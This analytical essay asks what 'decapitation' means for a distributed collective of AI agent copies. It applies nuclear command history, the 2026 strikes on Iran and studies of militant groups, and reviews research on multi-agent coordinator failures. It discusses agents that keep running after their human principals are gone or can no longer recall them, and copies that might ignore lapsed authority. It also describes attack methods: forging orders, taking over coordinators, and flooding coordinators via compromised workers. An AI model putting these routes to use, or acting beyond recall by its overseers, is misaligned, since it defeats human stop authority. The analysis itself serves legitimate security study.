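# What counts as decapitation for a distributed AI agent or collective

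## What is a decapitation strike, and what could one mean for an AI that runs as many copies?

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to stop an opponent from acting by removing what directs it rather than destroying its forces. *What Is Information Warfare?* (Libicki, 1995) counts among its forerunners the ancient custom of seizing the enemy's king, the sharpshooters who aimed at generals in the American Civil War, and the downing of Admiral Yamamoto's plane in the Second World War. The name became common in nuclear strategy in the early 1980s, when American analysts began to argue publicly that a Soviet attack on American leaders and their communications could leave many of the country's weapons intact but nobody able to order their use.

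A strike on a king has to remove one person, but it is much less clear what a strike on an AI that runs as many copies would have to remove. An AI model is a file of numbers that any suitable computer can load, so hundreds of copies can work towards the same ends in several places at once, and a site that loses its copies can start more. Something still directs the copies. It may be the people who instruct them, a program that divides up the work, a secret key that makes orders valid, a plan they all read from, or the file itself. Strategists have written little about which of these an attacker would need to hit. They have written a great deal about nuclear command, which is an older form of the same problem, but any lesson drawn from it for AI is an inference.

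### Striking the command instead of the weapons

The president is one part of the system that directs a nuclear force. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, Carter (1985) divided the American system into command posts, sensors, communications links and procedures. Command posts keep leaders alive and in touch. Sensors warn of an attack and record where the bombs fell. Links carry warnings in and orders out, and procedures cover everything from rescuing the leadership to the radio frequency that crews tune to. An attacker can target any of the four. Carter judged that leaders in a bunker would be helpless without warning displays, codes, terminals and a trained staff, so saving the president alone would not help much.

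Strategists call an attack on an opponent's weapons counterforce. The term overlaps somewhat with decapitation, since the University of Illinois glossary *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* lists the adversary's command structure as a counterforce target alongside its military forces. But there are far fewer command targets than weapons targets, which is much of what makes decapitation tempting. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, judged that individual weapons would probably survive a dedicated attack in fairly large numbers, while the organisations that managed them would not. He estimated that either superpower could incapacitate the other's command system with 1 to 5 percent of its arsenal, and that 1 percent would likely be enough. His figures are for the arsenals of the 1980s, and he doesn't show his calculations. The imbalance seems to have lasted,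 though. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, estimated that even the United States, with its dispersed and redundant system, has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its missiles, bombers and submarines.

Libicki describes two ways to decapitate an enemy force. A blow to the head kills the commander or wrecks the command centre, while severing the neck cuts communications but leaves the commander alive. American forces tried both against Iraq in 1991, with mixed results. Iraqi front-line troops, used to rigid control from above, showed little initiative once they had fewer links to their commanders, although Libicki notes that long deprivation and carpet bombing may also explain their collapse. Yet by the end of the war the allies had more command targets left to attack than at the start, though less important ones. The Iraqis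 turned out to have radio systems left behind by Western oil contractors and rural telephone networks that bypassed the big cities. Unlike the Iraqi troops, North Vietnamese units could operate for long periods with no contact at all.

Press points out that a strike can succeed by only delaying the command's decision or order, if other weapons destroy the missiles on the ground in the meantime.

### The always/never dilemma

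A nuclear state could make itself very hard to decapitate by letting every missile crew fire on its own judgement, but it would then have to trust every crew. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. As Arceneaux (2023) puts it in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, weapons should always launch when ordered but never without proper authorisation, and measures that serve one requirement tend to harm the other. One such measure is the permissive action link, which Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes as a lock designed into the warhead that needs the right code and allows only a limited number of tries. The lock delays a rogue crew, but it equally delays a loyal crew whose only source of the code has just died. Steinbruner concluded that armed forces that kept such peacetime safeguards unaltered deep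 into a crisis would risk decisive defeat through the loss of their central command. Fear of decapitation therefore pushes states to loosen control, for instance by granting commanders authority in advance, which is called predelegation. Arceneaux classifies states by whether they hand over the ability to fire in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. A late handover protects best against accidents and unauthorised use, but worst against decapitation. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add strict civilian control as a third requirement, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma.

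The effect of a decapitation strike then depends largely on what a force does when it receives no orders. Carter describes bombers that take off on warning, fly north to wait, and return to base if no order reaches them. Narang says a force built this way "fails safe." A force "fails deadly" if its crews can still use their weapons after the leaders are dead or the links are down. Decapitation may well disable a force that fails safe, but Libicki warns that it could backfire against troops who are not waiting for an order to fire. Jones (2019) similarly warns in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that denying a country the use of its nuclear forces could avert or limit a pending strike, but could also trigger unexpected actions from those forces.

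### The parts of a distributed AI actor

A distributed AI actor is a group of running copies of one or more AI models that act towards common goals. Each model is defined by its weights, a file of learned numbers from which computers can run any number of copies. Each copy has its own context and memory, so two copies of the same model can know different things about their task.

The work typically begins with an instruction from a principal, a person or body the agents are meant to obey. A coordinator (called an "orchestrator" in the technical literature) breaks the instruction into tasks and assigns them. The coordinator may be a copy of the model or an ordinary program. It writes the tasks into a shared plan, which holds goals, tasks and findings. The other copies read their tasks there, do them, and write back what they found. For important orders, such as an order to shut down a network,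 the copies may also require a signature made with a signing key, a secret number that lets its holder issue orders others can verify as authentic without knowing the number.

This gives five candidates for the head: the principals, the coordinator, the signing key, the shared plan and the weights. Four of them have rough counterparts in a nuclear command. The principals resemble the president and the secretary of defense, the coordinator resembles the staff of a command post, the key resembles the launch codes, and the shared plan resembles the war plan combined with sensor data. The weights have no real counterpart, because no army has a file that lets it produce another thousand trained soldiers, or another general, as quickly as a program loads. This difference is the main reason to doubt that nuclear experience fully applies to AI.

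The candidates also serve different functions for the actor. Principals set its aims and usually hold stop authority, the recognised power to make all copies cease acting. The key authorises its actions, the coordinator keeps the copies working together, and the plan serves as its memory. The weights perform none of these functions directly, but every copy that performs one runs on them.

### An invented actor at five sites

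Suppose a government runs 500 copies of one model at five data centres, A to E, to defend its computer networks and disrupt those of an opponent. The example is designed so that the system's parts are spread unevenly across the centres.

| Part | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Copies | 100 at each of the five sites |
| Weights | A complete file at every site |
| Signing key | Five shares, one at each site; any three suffice to sign |
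| Shared plan | Full versions at A, B and C |
| Coordinator | One, now running at A; any site can restart it |
| Principals | Two officials, either of whom may give instructions |

The key is a 3-of-5 threshold key. Its makers split it into five shares, and signing requires any three of them, so no single site can sign alone.

Now a missile destroys site A. The actor loses 100 copies, the running coordinator, one share of the key and one version of the plan. It keeps 400 copies, four shares, two versions of the plan, four files of weights and both officials. Everything it lost exists or can be restarted elsewhere, so in one sense the strike removed nothing that directs the actor, although for a while no coordinator is assigning tasks.

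Libicki distinguished two kinds of decentralisation for military command centres, and the distinction fits this actor well. In physical decentralisation, the architecture stays central, and its owner protects it by scattering and duplicating the hardware. In virtual decentralisation, the subunits can operate on their own, and the centre only improves their decisions. The five-site actor certainly has the physical kind. Whether it also has the virtual kind depends on how well the 400 remaining copies work without a coordinator, which can't be determined from a list of the actor's parts and their locations.

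### When a part counts as a head

Time can settle it. For any function, let *R* be the replacement time: how long the actor needs to restore that function after losing the part that performed it. Let *T* be the time the situation allows, meaning how long the actor can go without the function before it fails at what it is trying to do. A part is the head for a function if

*R* > *T*.

*R* is the sum of several delays. The surviving parts must detect the loss, choose a replacement, start it, give it the information it needs, and get the rest of the actor to accept its orders. Starting a new copy from the weights may be the quickest of these steps, so the ease of copying an AI does not by itself make *R* small.

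The American nuclear case shows that one part can be a head for one purpose and not for another. Carter gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for a Soviet land-based missile and 10 for one fired from a submarine off the coast, so *T* is under half an hour if the United States wants to launch its own land-based missiles before the attack destroys them in their silos. Feaver and Geers describe the legal succession from president to vice president to Speaker of the House and onwards as cumbersome, and think planners have good reason to fear that it would move too slowly. The president is therefore a head for a launch under attack. But missile submarines could survive such an attack, and Carter notes that they do not depend on rapid communications to do their job. If retaliation can wait for days, the same succession may be fast enough, provided that somebody in the line of succession and some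 link to the submarines survive. None of these authors uses the test, so applying it to their figures is an inference, but it explains why they worry about some losses more than others.

The same applies to the five-site actor, again with invented numbers. Suppose another site needs two minutes to notice that the coordinator has gone and restart it. If the copies are searching captured files and each has several hours of work assigned, the gap does no harm and the coordinator is not a head. The coordinator is a head if the copies are fighting off an intrusion and someone must redistribute the work every thirty seconds. Suppose instead that both officials die and the government needs two days to appoint successors. The copies may carry on with their existing aims for those two days without much trouble. But if the opponent offers a ceasefire that lapses in six hours, and only the officials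 had stop authority, they were the head for stopping. Carter raised this problem about American suggestions that the United States might attack the Soviet leadership, asking who would be left to cooperate in ending the war if the attack succeeded.

Neither *R* nor *T* is fixed. *R* depends on what else the strike has hit, since a coordinator that can restart in two minutes from any surviving site cannot restart if no site survives. An attacker can also shorten *T*. A two-minute gap that does no harm on an ordinary day may be ruinous if a second attack arrives during it, which applies Press's point about delay to software. *T* also depends on how much the actor is trying to do. Press observes that a state that wants only to retaliate against a preselected list of targets needs little from its command system. A state that plans to use a few nuclear weapons to halt a conventional war needs far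 more, because it must follow the battle, track its surviving weapons, draw up new plans, judge their effects and still be able to negotiate. The same damage may stop the second state from acting but not the first. This suggests that an AI actor with a long queue of independent tasks should have fewer heads than one whose copies must keep adjusting to each other.

This test is hard to apply from outside. Libicki watched a Pentagon-sponsored war game in 1994 in which neither side could work out how the other's information systems were wired. For most of the proposed operations, nobody could prove what would succeed, or even what "success" meant. To work out *R* for somebody else's AI, an attacker would need to know its restart procedures as well as its wiring.

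### Four things an attacker can do to a head

An attacker can destroy a head, isolate it, take it over or impersonate it. Destruction is the simplest, as with the missile on site A. In isolation, which is Libicki's severed neck, the head still works, but its messages do not arrive or none reach it.

An isolated head can reconnect after it has been replaced. Feaver and Geers call this the problem of "multiple presidents", which arises if command passes down the line of succession during a war and links to the earlier officeholders then recover and fail again. The five-site actor could easily have the same problem. If an attacker cuts the cables to site A but leaves the building standing, the coordinator there keeps assigning tasks to its 100 copies. Another site, receiving no messages from it, starts a second coordinator for the other 400. The actor then has two coordinators when an engineer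 repairs the cables.

An attacker who takes over a head controls it directly. For example, an intruder with administrator access to the coordinator's machine can assign tasks that pass every check the copies can make. An attacker can also impersonate a head, leaving it alone and sending messages that the copies mistake for its own, such as forged instructions from an official. Nuclear forces guard against forgery by encrypting the launch order, but some protections against decapitation weaken this guard. Feaver and Geers note that a commander who holds launch authority in advance must be able to make even an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. An AI actor would presumably face the same trade-off, since each additional person or site that can issue valid orders alone makes its head harder to silence but easier to impersonate.

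Destruction and isolation produce silence, which the other parts can detect with a simple timer. Takeover and impersonation need not produce any, so replacement may not begin for hours or days, and *R* grows by however long the deception lasts. Libicki made a related argument that compromising an enemy's command may be more useful than destroying it, because a wrecked network can prompt an immediate search for alternatives, while a subtly degraded one may not. He acknowledged that the attacker can hardly tell whether this has worked, and that commanders understandably prefer visible damage.

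A forged order that makes all 500 copies stop work fits the definition of decapitation, because it halts the actor through what directs it. If the order instead makes them attack their own government's networks, it is a takeover but not a decapitation, because the copies keep working, now for someone else. Attackers can also combine methods. Impersonating the two officials is much less risky after cutting their communication lines, because they can't easily contradict the message.

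## If the humans in charge are killed or cut off, do the agents stop?

Whether AI agents stop when their principals die or drop out of contact depends first on the authority the agents already hold, and later on whether anyone still pays for the computers they run on. Few organisations stop at once when they lose their leaders. Those that carry on have usually decided beforehand who may act without asking, and programmers can build the same arrangement into software. The evidence comes from human organisations because no wartime strike on the principals of a distributed AI actor is known.

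### The strikes on Iran in 2026

The largest recent test came on 28 February 2026, when Israeli aircraft bombed the Tehran compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and killed him while he was meeting senior defence officials. The attack also killed the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards (a military force that operates alongside the regular army), according to *Killing Khamenei* (Usher, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also listed several department heads of the general staff among the dead, including the head of planning and operations. The strikes therefore killed both the leader and people who turned his decisions into orders.

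Iran fired back almost immediately. On the first day it launched 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates alone, according to Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026). A day later the Emirates reported that they had intercepted 541 drones and 165 ballistic missiles since the war began, while Kuwait reported 283 drones and 97 missiles, and Bahrain 145 and 45. If the Emirati figures are right, at least 332 of the drones fired at the Emirates came on the second day, more than on the first, although the top commanders were already dead. By the fourth day Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

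The fire then fell steeply. Israeli warnings to civilians suggest at least 20 missile barrages on 28 February, but only four in the next 24 hours. *Number of Iranian ballistic missiles fired plunges* (Carnahan, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 4 March that missile launches were 86 percent and drone launches 73 percent below their opening level. The decapitation is one possible explanation. The Institute for the Study of War thought the loss of commanders was probably hampering the response. It pointed to small, badly timed waves of missiles and to reports that orders were not getting through and that some soldiers had stopped coming to their bases for fear of air strikes.

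But American and Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers at the same time. Israel's military reported disabling 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by day 16. CSIS says a breakdown of command may have contributed, mainly to the initial drop in launches, and that Iran may also have been saving ammunition. If missing commanders had been the main problem, launch rates should have recovered as successors took over. They rebounded only slightly, and on 25 March they were still more than 90 percent down, according to American figures in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026). This suggests that the lasting decline came mostly from lost launchers and missiles. It is much harder to say how much of the early drop came from confusion.

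### Orders given in advance

On 1 March an Iranian drone hit foreign workers' housing at the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. When Al Jazeera pressed Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about such attacks, he said that "what happened in Oman was not our choice". *Iran's military units are acting independently* (Arab Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that the units were by then "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance.

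Iran had a doctrine, known as mosaic defence, for fighting on if its leaders were killed or cut off. It divides the Revolutionary Guards into 31 provincial commands. According to CAPSS, an Indian centre for strategic studies, each command has its own intelligence service, missile and drone stocks and supply chain, and the authority to act on general instructions without real-time orders from Tehran. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) traces the doctrine to 2005 and notes that its full form is meant to defeat a ground invasion.

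There are good reasons to doubt the official account. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian went further than Araghchi, apologising to Iran's neighbours and saying that the armed forces had acted on their own initiative after losing their commanders. Middle East Forum found this unconvincing, because Iran had hit the Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours and in large numbers, which looks like a regional plan. Both men also had an obvious motive for blaming isolated units. Still, the objection weakens Pezeshkian's version more than Araghchi's. A plan that sets targets and a condition for starting is a kind of general instruction, and units that received it before the war could carry it out together with nobody directing them, though they would be much worse at changing it. The strike on Duqm, if it really was a mistake, would fit that pattern.

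In the previous war, in June 2025, Israel also killed senior Iranian commanders on the first day, and the disruption delayed Iran's initial retaliation. Carvalho and Rego argue that Iran fully implemented mosaic defence only in 2026, partly in response to that experience. They add that the American build-up before the second war gave Iran time to coordinate its responses. The improvement may therefore be due as much to the warning as to the doctrine.

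Stopping the attacks seems to have been harder than starting them. Pezeshkian said that an interim council had decided on 6 March to order an end to attacks on neighbouring countries, unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. According to Gambrell, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Iran’s Assembly of Experts picks 56-year-old Mojtaba Khamenei as next Supreme Leader*, Saudi Arabia replied that Iran had not carried out the halt during his speech or afterwards. The order may not have reached the units, they may have ignored it, or the government may never have meant it. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) warned of this danger, a military acting on authority delegated in advance with nobody able to recall it. In mid-March Israel killed Ali Larijani, who had been in indirect talks with Washington and was one of the people who might have negotiated an end to the conflict.

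But instructions given in advance can also cover stopping. According to Iran International, a Persian-language news outlet, Araghchi said of the June 2025 war that Iran's leadership had already decided to stop if the other side did. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, notes that by his account the national security council had secured Khamenei's authorisation beforehand, and that Khamenei was cut off from the council when Iran accepted the ceasefire. This again rests on Araghchi's word. If he is right, Iran could stop fighting in 2025 without reaching the supreme leader, because he had already handed over that decision.

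### Replacing the supreme leader

Iran replaced its leadership in stages. By 1 March a three-member leadership council had taken over the supreme leader's duties and held its second meeting. On 9 March the authorities announced that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba. According to *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (Keath and Rising, 2026), Ahmad Vahidi led the Revolutionary Guards as acting commander until the new leader formally confirmed him and other senior officers in August. By the end of that month, Mojtaba Khamenei had still not appeared in public or in any video or audio recording.

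Araghchi boasted in March that the system had immediately provided a replacement, in an interview reported by Dawn (2026). The office was certainly filled, but it is less clear whether the elder Khamenei's son has taken over what his father did. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in July, in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, that the son did not send even a written message to the main ceremonies of his father's funeral. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions. They have kept the state in existence and fighting. The strikes did not bring in leaders with milder aims, and Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) judges the new commanders at least as aggressive as the dead ones.

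By the replacement test, the supreme leader was not a head for retaliation, since the units could retaliate without him. The missing commanders may have been heads for coordinating large barrages during the first days. The failed halt in March looks like the loss of a head for stopping, but it could also mean that the government did not really want to stop.

### Why the statistical studies disagree

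Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) covers 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which a state removed a militant group's leader or another senior member. Jordan counted an incident as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. She compared the results with the rate at which groups collapse without decapitation and found that decapitation did not raise it. Among religious groups, 17 percent collapsed after losing leaders, compared with 33 percent of those that kept them. Large and old groups also tended to survive.

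Two studies published in 2012 were more favourable to decapitation. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* compared successful and failed attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts from 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Success raised the government's chance of defeating the insurgency by roughly 30 percentage points, and insurgent attacks were more likely to decline. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* tracked how long 207 terrorist groups lasted between 1970 and 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not. This effect halved over a group's first ten years and had almost disappeared after twenty.

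Much of the disagreement comes from what each author counted. Johnston and Price looked at the top leader, while Jordan included deputies and other senior figures, whom a group can presumably lose more easily than its founder. Jordan also used a two-year limit, but in Price's data only about 30 percent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years. A strike that shortened a group's life from fifteen years to six would count as a failure for Jordan and a success for Price, because they chose different values of *T*. Johnston measured whether insurgencies lost the war or carried out fewer attacks, either of which can happen without the group ceasing to exist.

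The comparison groups differ as well. States choose whom to hunt, and they probably put most effort into the groups that are hardest to destroy. If so, decapitated groups would outlast others even if every strike did them some harm, and Jordan's result would be too pessimistic about decapitation. Johnston's design handles this better because he compares only cases in which a state tried to remove the leader, and chance often decided whether the leader died. Even then, a government that finds its target may have better intelligence, which would help it win anyway. These differences in method don't explain every disagreement between the studies. Price found that religious groups were easier to destroy after a decapitation than nationalist ones, which is hard to reconcile with Jordan's figures.

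None of the three samples consists of states, so they provide little direct evidence about Iran. The Islamic Republic was 47 years old in 2026, well past the age at which Price's effect disappears. In a second study, *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), Jordan argued that groups survive when they have support from the surrounding population and a bureaucracy with written rules and divided duties. Rajan makes a similar case for states in *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (2026), and finds that Iran has the strong institutions, cohesive elite and nationalist legitimacy that let regimes outlive their leaders.

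### What Eisenhower delegated

In the 1950s, the United States wrote its own instructions for the loss of a president. The documents stayed secret for decades, until the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, obtained and published many of them. President Dwight Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons for air defence in 1956 and a broader policy in 1957. In 1959, a few senior commanders received detailed instructions, including the heads of American forces in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific, and the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers.

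The commanders could use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against an attack by air or sea, to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the country, and to protect major American forces abroad from a serious attack by the Soviet bloc. They could do so only when there was no time to get a decision from the president or a lawful successor. Feaver and Geers took the title of their study from the wording of this condition. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach someone entitled to decide. The instructions also required safeguards against a commander assuming it through accident or misinformation.

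The delegation specified who could act, with what, after which events and for how long, but it still worried the next administration. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. A commander could lose contact because a telephone line had failed, even if the president was alive.

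Instructions of this kind can also become outdated without anybody noticing. By 1968, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or could not be found during an attack, even if the attack was small or accidental, or came from only one of the two countries. Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought this dangerous, and Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response. He could change the instructions because he was alive and in office, but after a successful decapitation the existing ones would stay in force.

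### Three ways to give agents authority

The same choices apply to AI agents, though what follows is inferred from the human cases. In the example of the government's 500 copies at five sites, the two officials die and their successors need two days to take over. The table shows three arrangements for this case.

| Arrangement | What the copies do after the strike | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
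| Ask before each act | Finish the current step, then wait for two days | Cutting the line to the officials is enough to stop them |
| Standing instructions | Carry on as before | They may carry on after the reason for acting has gone |
| Authority that lapses | Carry on until the last renewal runs out | The attacker can wait for the lapse or forge a renewal |

Agents that ask for approval before acting fail safe, in Narang's sense, if the software treats silence as a refusal. Their principals are a head, because losing them would stop almost everything the agents do. But this arrangement would be hard to run at scale. If each of 500 copies asked for one approval every ten minutes, the two officials would receive 3,000 requests an hour, or 25 a minute each. In practice they would hand most approvals to a larger staff or another program. An attacker would then have to target that staff or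 program, and killing the officials might not stop much.

Copies with standing instructions can carry them out without the officials, but they still need the officials to change their aims. Without them, copies that attack an opponent's networks may hit a mediator, as the Iranian drone did at Duqm, or miss the start of a ceasefire. Language models can interpret an instruction more flexibly than a missile crew can read a target list, so they might recognise that the situation has changed, but they might also misinterpret the instruction with no one to correct them. A stop condition like the one Araghchi described for 2025 would help if the copies could verify that the other side had stopped.

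Lapsing authority lies between the two, and its effect depends on simple arithmetic. Let *L* be how long each renewal lasts and *r* the interval between renewals. When contact ends, the copies have between *L* − *r* and *L* left, depending on when the last renewal came. With *R* as the time needed to install successors, the actor can be sure of avoiding a halt only if

*L* ≥ *R* + *r*.

Suppose a renewal lasts 60 hours and the officials renew every 24. If the officials are killed, the copies have between 36 and 60 hours left, and the successors need 48 hours to take over. A strike at a random moment therefore has an even chance of causing a halt. An attacker who knows the schedule will strike just before a renewal is due and cause a 12-hour halt. Renewals that last 72 hours would prevent the halt, but the copies could then continue for up to three days after everybody able to stop them had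 died. Under Eisenhower's rule, by contrast, commanders gained their authority when contact failed and lost it when contact returned.

An actor can mix these arrangements. Its copies might read files under standing instructions, need a daily renewal to defend networks, and ask before they damage anything. The officials are then a head only for the most dangerous acts. Whether a limit holds also depends on what enforces it. An expiry date written only in a copy's instructions works only if the copy obeys it, whereas a server that rejects expired credentials will stop even a copy that tries to continue.

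The human studies probably understate how well software would hold up in the first hours. A soldier may stay home out of fear, and a militant may lose faith when the founder dies, but a copy of an AI agent can run its next step regardless of fear or loyalty. Jordan's bureaucratic groups survive partly because their procedures exist outside the leader's head, and an AI actor can keep nearly all of its procedures in files. Her other explanation for why groups survive, popular support, has no obvious equivalent in software.

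### Wu's "decapitation irrelevance"

In the self-published working paper *When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, Wu (2026) makes the most direct argument that killing leaders could stop mattering. Wu argues that a pre-emptive strike reduces the danger to the attacker only if it can disrupt a human decision on which retaliation depends. If a state has authorised retaliation beforehand, has shielded its execution from human intervention at the time, and no longer needs its leaders alive to carry it out, then killing them does not change how likely, large or certain the retaliation will be. Wu calls this condition decapitation irrelevance.

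The claim is narrower than its name suggests, because it requires all of these conditions and concerns retaliation, which is only one of the things leaders direct. Wu also says that people decide before the crisis whether to retaliate, and that AI helps carry out that decision rather than making it. Standing instructions could in principle meet the same conditions without AI, which mainly makes complicated instructions easier to carry out without supervision.

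Iran met the conditions at best partly. It was clearly likely to retaliate with or without Khamenei, which supports Wu. But the retaliation shrank within days. The loss of commanders may have contributed, though the strikes also hit launchers. An attacker who cannot prevent retaliation by killing leaders may still reduce it by destroying weapons, or data centres in the case of AI, so decapitation irrelevance does not by itself make a first strike pointless. Wu's claim that killing leaders would no longer alter strategic outcomes goes too far if those outcomes include how a war ends. The insulation that lets retaliation continue without its leaders would also keep surviving leaders, or their successors, from calling it off.

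### The resources that people hold

Agents that can act without their principals still need computers, electricity and network connections, which people or institutions usually control. Somebody has an account with the computing provider, pays the bills, renews the contracts and answers when the provider asks whether a burst of unusual activity is legitimate. Somebody also has the legal authority that makes a supplier willing to serve the agents. *T* is much longer for these functions than for tactical decisions. A provider may tolerate an unpaid invoice for weeks, but a security team that suspects a stolen account can suspend it in minutes.

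Killing the two officials would usually do little damage here, because their ministry owns the data centres and has other people who can approve payments. A small group is more vulnerable if its founder pays for everything with a personal card and is the only one who knows the passwords. Its agents might run normally for a week after the founder's death, then stop when the bank freezes the account. Such a group resembles Price's young terrorist groups, which had not yet turned their founder's knowledge and contacts into an organisation. Agents that hold cryptocurrency could pay without a bank, but they would still need a provider willing to accept it.

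An attacker exploiting this dependence would often do better to target the institution than its leaders, for instance by persuading a provider to close the institution's accounts or a bank to block its payments. This cuts the actor off from its resources, and it may require a court order or a sanctions listing rather than a military strike. A government with its own data centres and power plants is much less exposed, but it still needs technicians to replace failed disks and keep the cooling running, and they might be afraid to come to work, as some Iranian soldiers reportedly were.

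## If the coordinating process is stopped, does the work stop?

A distributed AI actor can lose its coordinator while keeping its principals and data centres. The effect on its work depends on how often the copies need new instructions and how soon a replacement coordinator can start. Researchers have run many tests on teams of language models in which a member, sometimes the coordinator, makes mistakes, but they have much less evidence about what happens when the coordinator stops running.

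### What a coordinator does

*Agents that Matter* (2026) describes a typical coordinator, a language model that can only write text and has no tools for searching or acting. It starts by writing a plan with one subtask for each worker. If the plan is malformed, the software substitutes a generic one. The coordinator then repeatedly reads everything the workers have found, sends them short messages before their next round of work, and decides after that round whether the team has enough evidence to answer. Once the team has enough, or reaches the limit on time or rounds, the coordinator merges the findings into a final answer.

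The damage from losing such a coordinator should therefore depend on when it stops. Workers that have not yet received a subtask have nothing to do. Workers in the middle of a round can finish it, but then wait for a message that doesn't come. After the last round, all the findings exist, but no process merges them.

Some teams depend on the coordinator less than others. In a centralised team, the workers hear only from the coordinator. A hybrid team also shows each worker what the others have found, so the workers might carry on for a while by building on each other's results. A flat team has no coordinator, and its members deal with each other directly. This requires a lot of communication in large groups, since the 500 copies in the five-site example would form 124,750 pairs. A single coordinator avoids that problem, but if every copy sends a 200-word report every ten minutes, the coordinator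 has 100,000 words to read each time.

In a layered team, a coordinator at each of five sites could direct 100 copies and send a summary to a top coordinator, which would then have only five summaries to read. If the top coordinator failed, each site could continue with its current share of the work, but work would no longer be moved between sites. If a site coordinator failed, only 100 of the 500 copies would lose their direction.

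The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents* reports that DARPA, the American military's research agency, sees central coordinators as a single point of failure. The agency also sees them as a bottleneck, because a coordinator can run out of room for everything it must read. Its DICE programme will test groups of agents that divide missions among themselves and offer a failed agent's task back to the group. The tests will run only in simulation, starting with about 500 agents, and are meant to reach 100,000. The first phase will compare these groups with centrally coordinated ones.

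### When the coordinator makes mistakes

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) reports some of the earliest experiments on this question. The researchers tested six team designs running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made one worker faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging other models' answers. On a 100-point scale, teams with a leader lost 5.5 points on average, flat teams 10.5, and teams that passed work down a line 23.7. The researchers think teams with a leader lost the least because a leader often sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one.

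The leaders in those tests were not faulty. In a smaller test, the researchers made two of AgentVerse's four agents faulty at once and gave the system the arithmetic puzzles. The table shows the percentage it solved.

| Faulty agents | Rewritten instructions | Errors inserted into messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28 |
| Solver | 16 | 20 |
| Solver and critic | 14 | 14 |
| Solver and planner | 2 | 12 |

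The puzzle set has only 50 questions, so each is worth two points. With rewritten instructions, the team lost seven more questions when the planner was faulty as well as the solver, and one more when the critic was. With inserted errors, the team lost only one more question with a faulty planner than with a faulty critic. The programming tests showed a modest difference in the same direction. One team scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who hands out the work, and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

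More recent work also found that coordinators caused most failures. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four systems for web research, programming, browsing and document retrieval, each with GPT-4o as coordinator, and classified their failures by hand. Coordinators caused 67.7 percent of the failures on average, and workers caused the rest. In the retrieval system, the coordinator's share was 79 percent. Coordinators commonly failed by losing track of the state of the task and then repeating themselves or stopping too early.

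These shares probably exaggerate how bad coordinators are. Zhu and colleagues point out that a coordinator often absorbs its workers' errors by rearranging the work, which demands more of its own reasoning. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so newer coordinators may fail less often. More importantly for decapitation, the share of failures a coordinator causes does not measure how the team would do without one. A team might fail mostly because of its coordinator's bad plans and still do worse with no plan.

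The finding suggests that an attacker could disable a coordinator without attacking it directly. If coordinators lose track when reports pile up, an attacker who controls a few workers could have them send long, contradictory ones. This is an inference, but Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect when the extra text came from the coordinator's own reasoning. As a coordinator, GPT-5 got 30 percent of steps right when set to reason briefly and 25 percent when set to reason at length, which they attribute to the reasoning crowding out the instructions and reports.

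There is also evidence that an agent's position can matter little. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), teams of language models solving school-level maths problems still reached agreement in most network layouts when six of seven members were malicious. They also performed well when the malicious members were in critical positions. This is probably because a model can check a school maths answer itself, whoever sent it. A worker that sees only its own part of a long operation cannot check the coordinator's plan in this way.

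### Voting and backup workers

If a single leader is a weakness, several agents could share the leader's job. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes a design called DecentLLMs, in which every worker answers the question and a group of evaluators scores all the answers. The software combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the evaluators' scores, so a few extreme scores have little influence. In one test with eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when six corrupt evaluators were added, but failed with seven.

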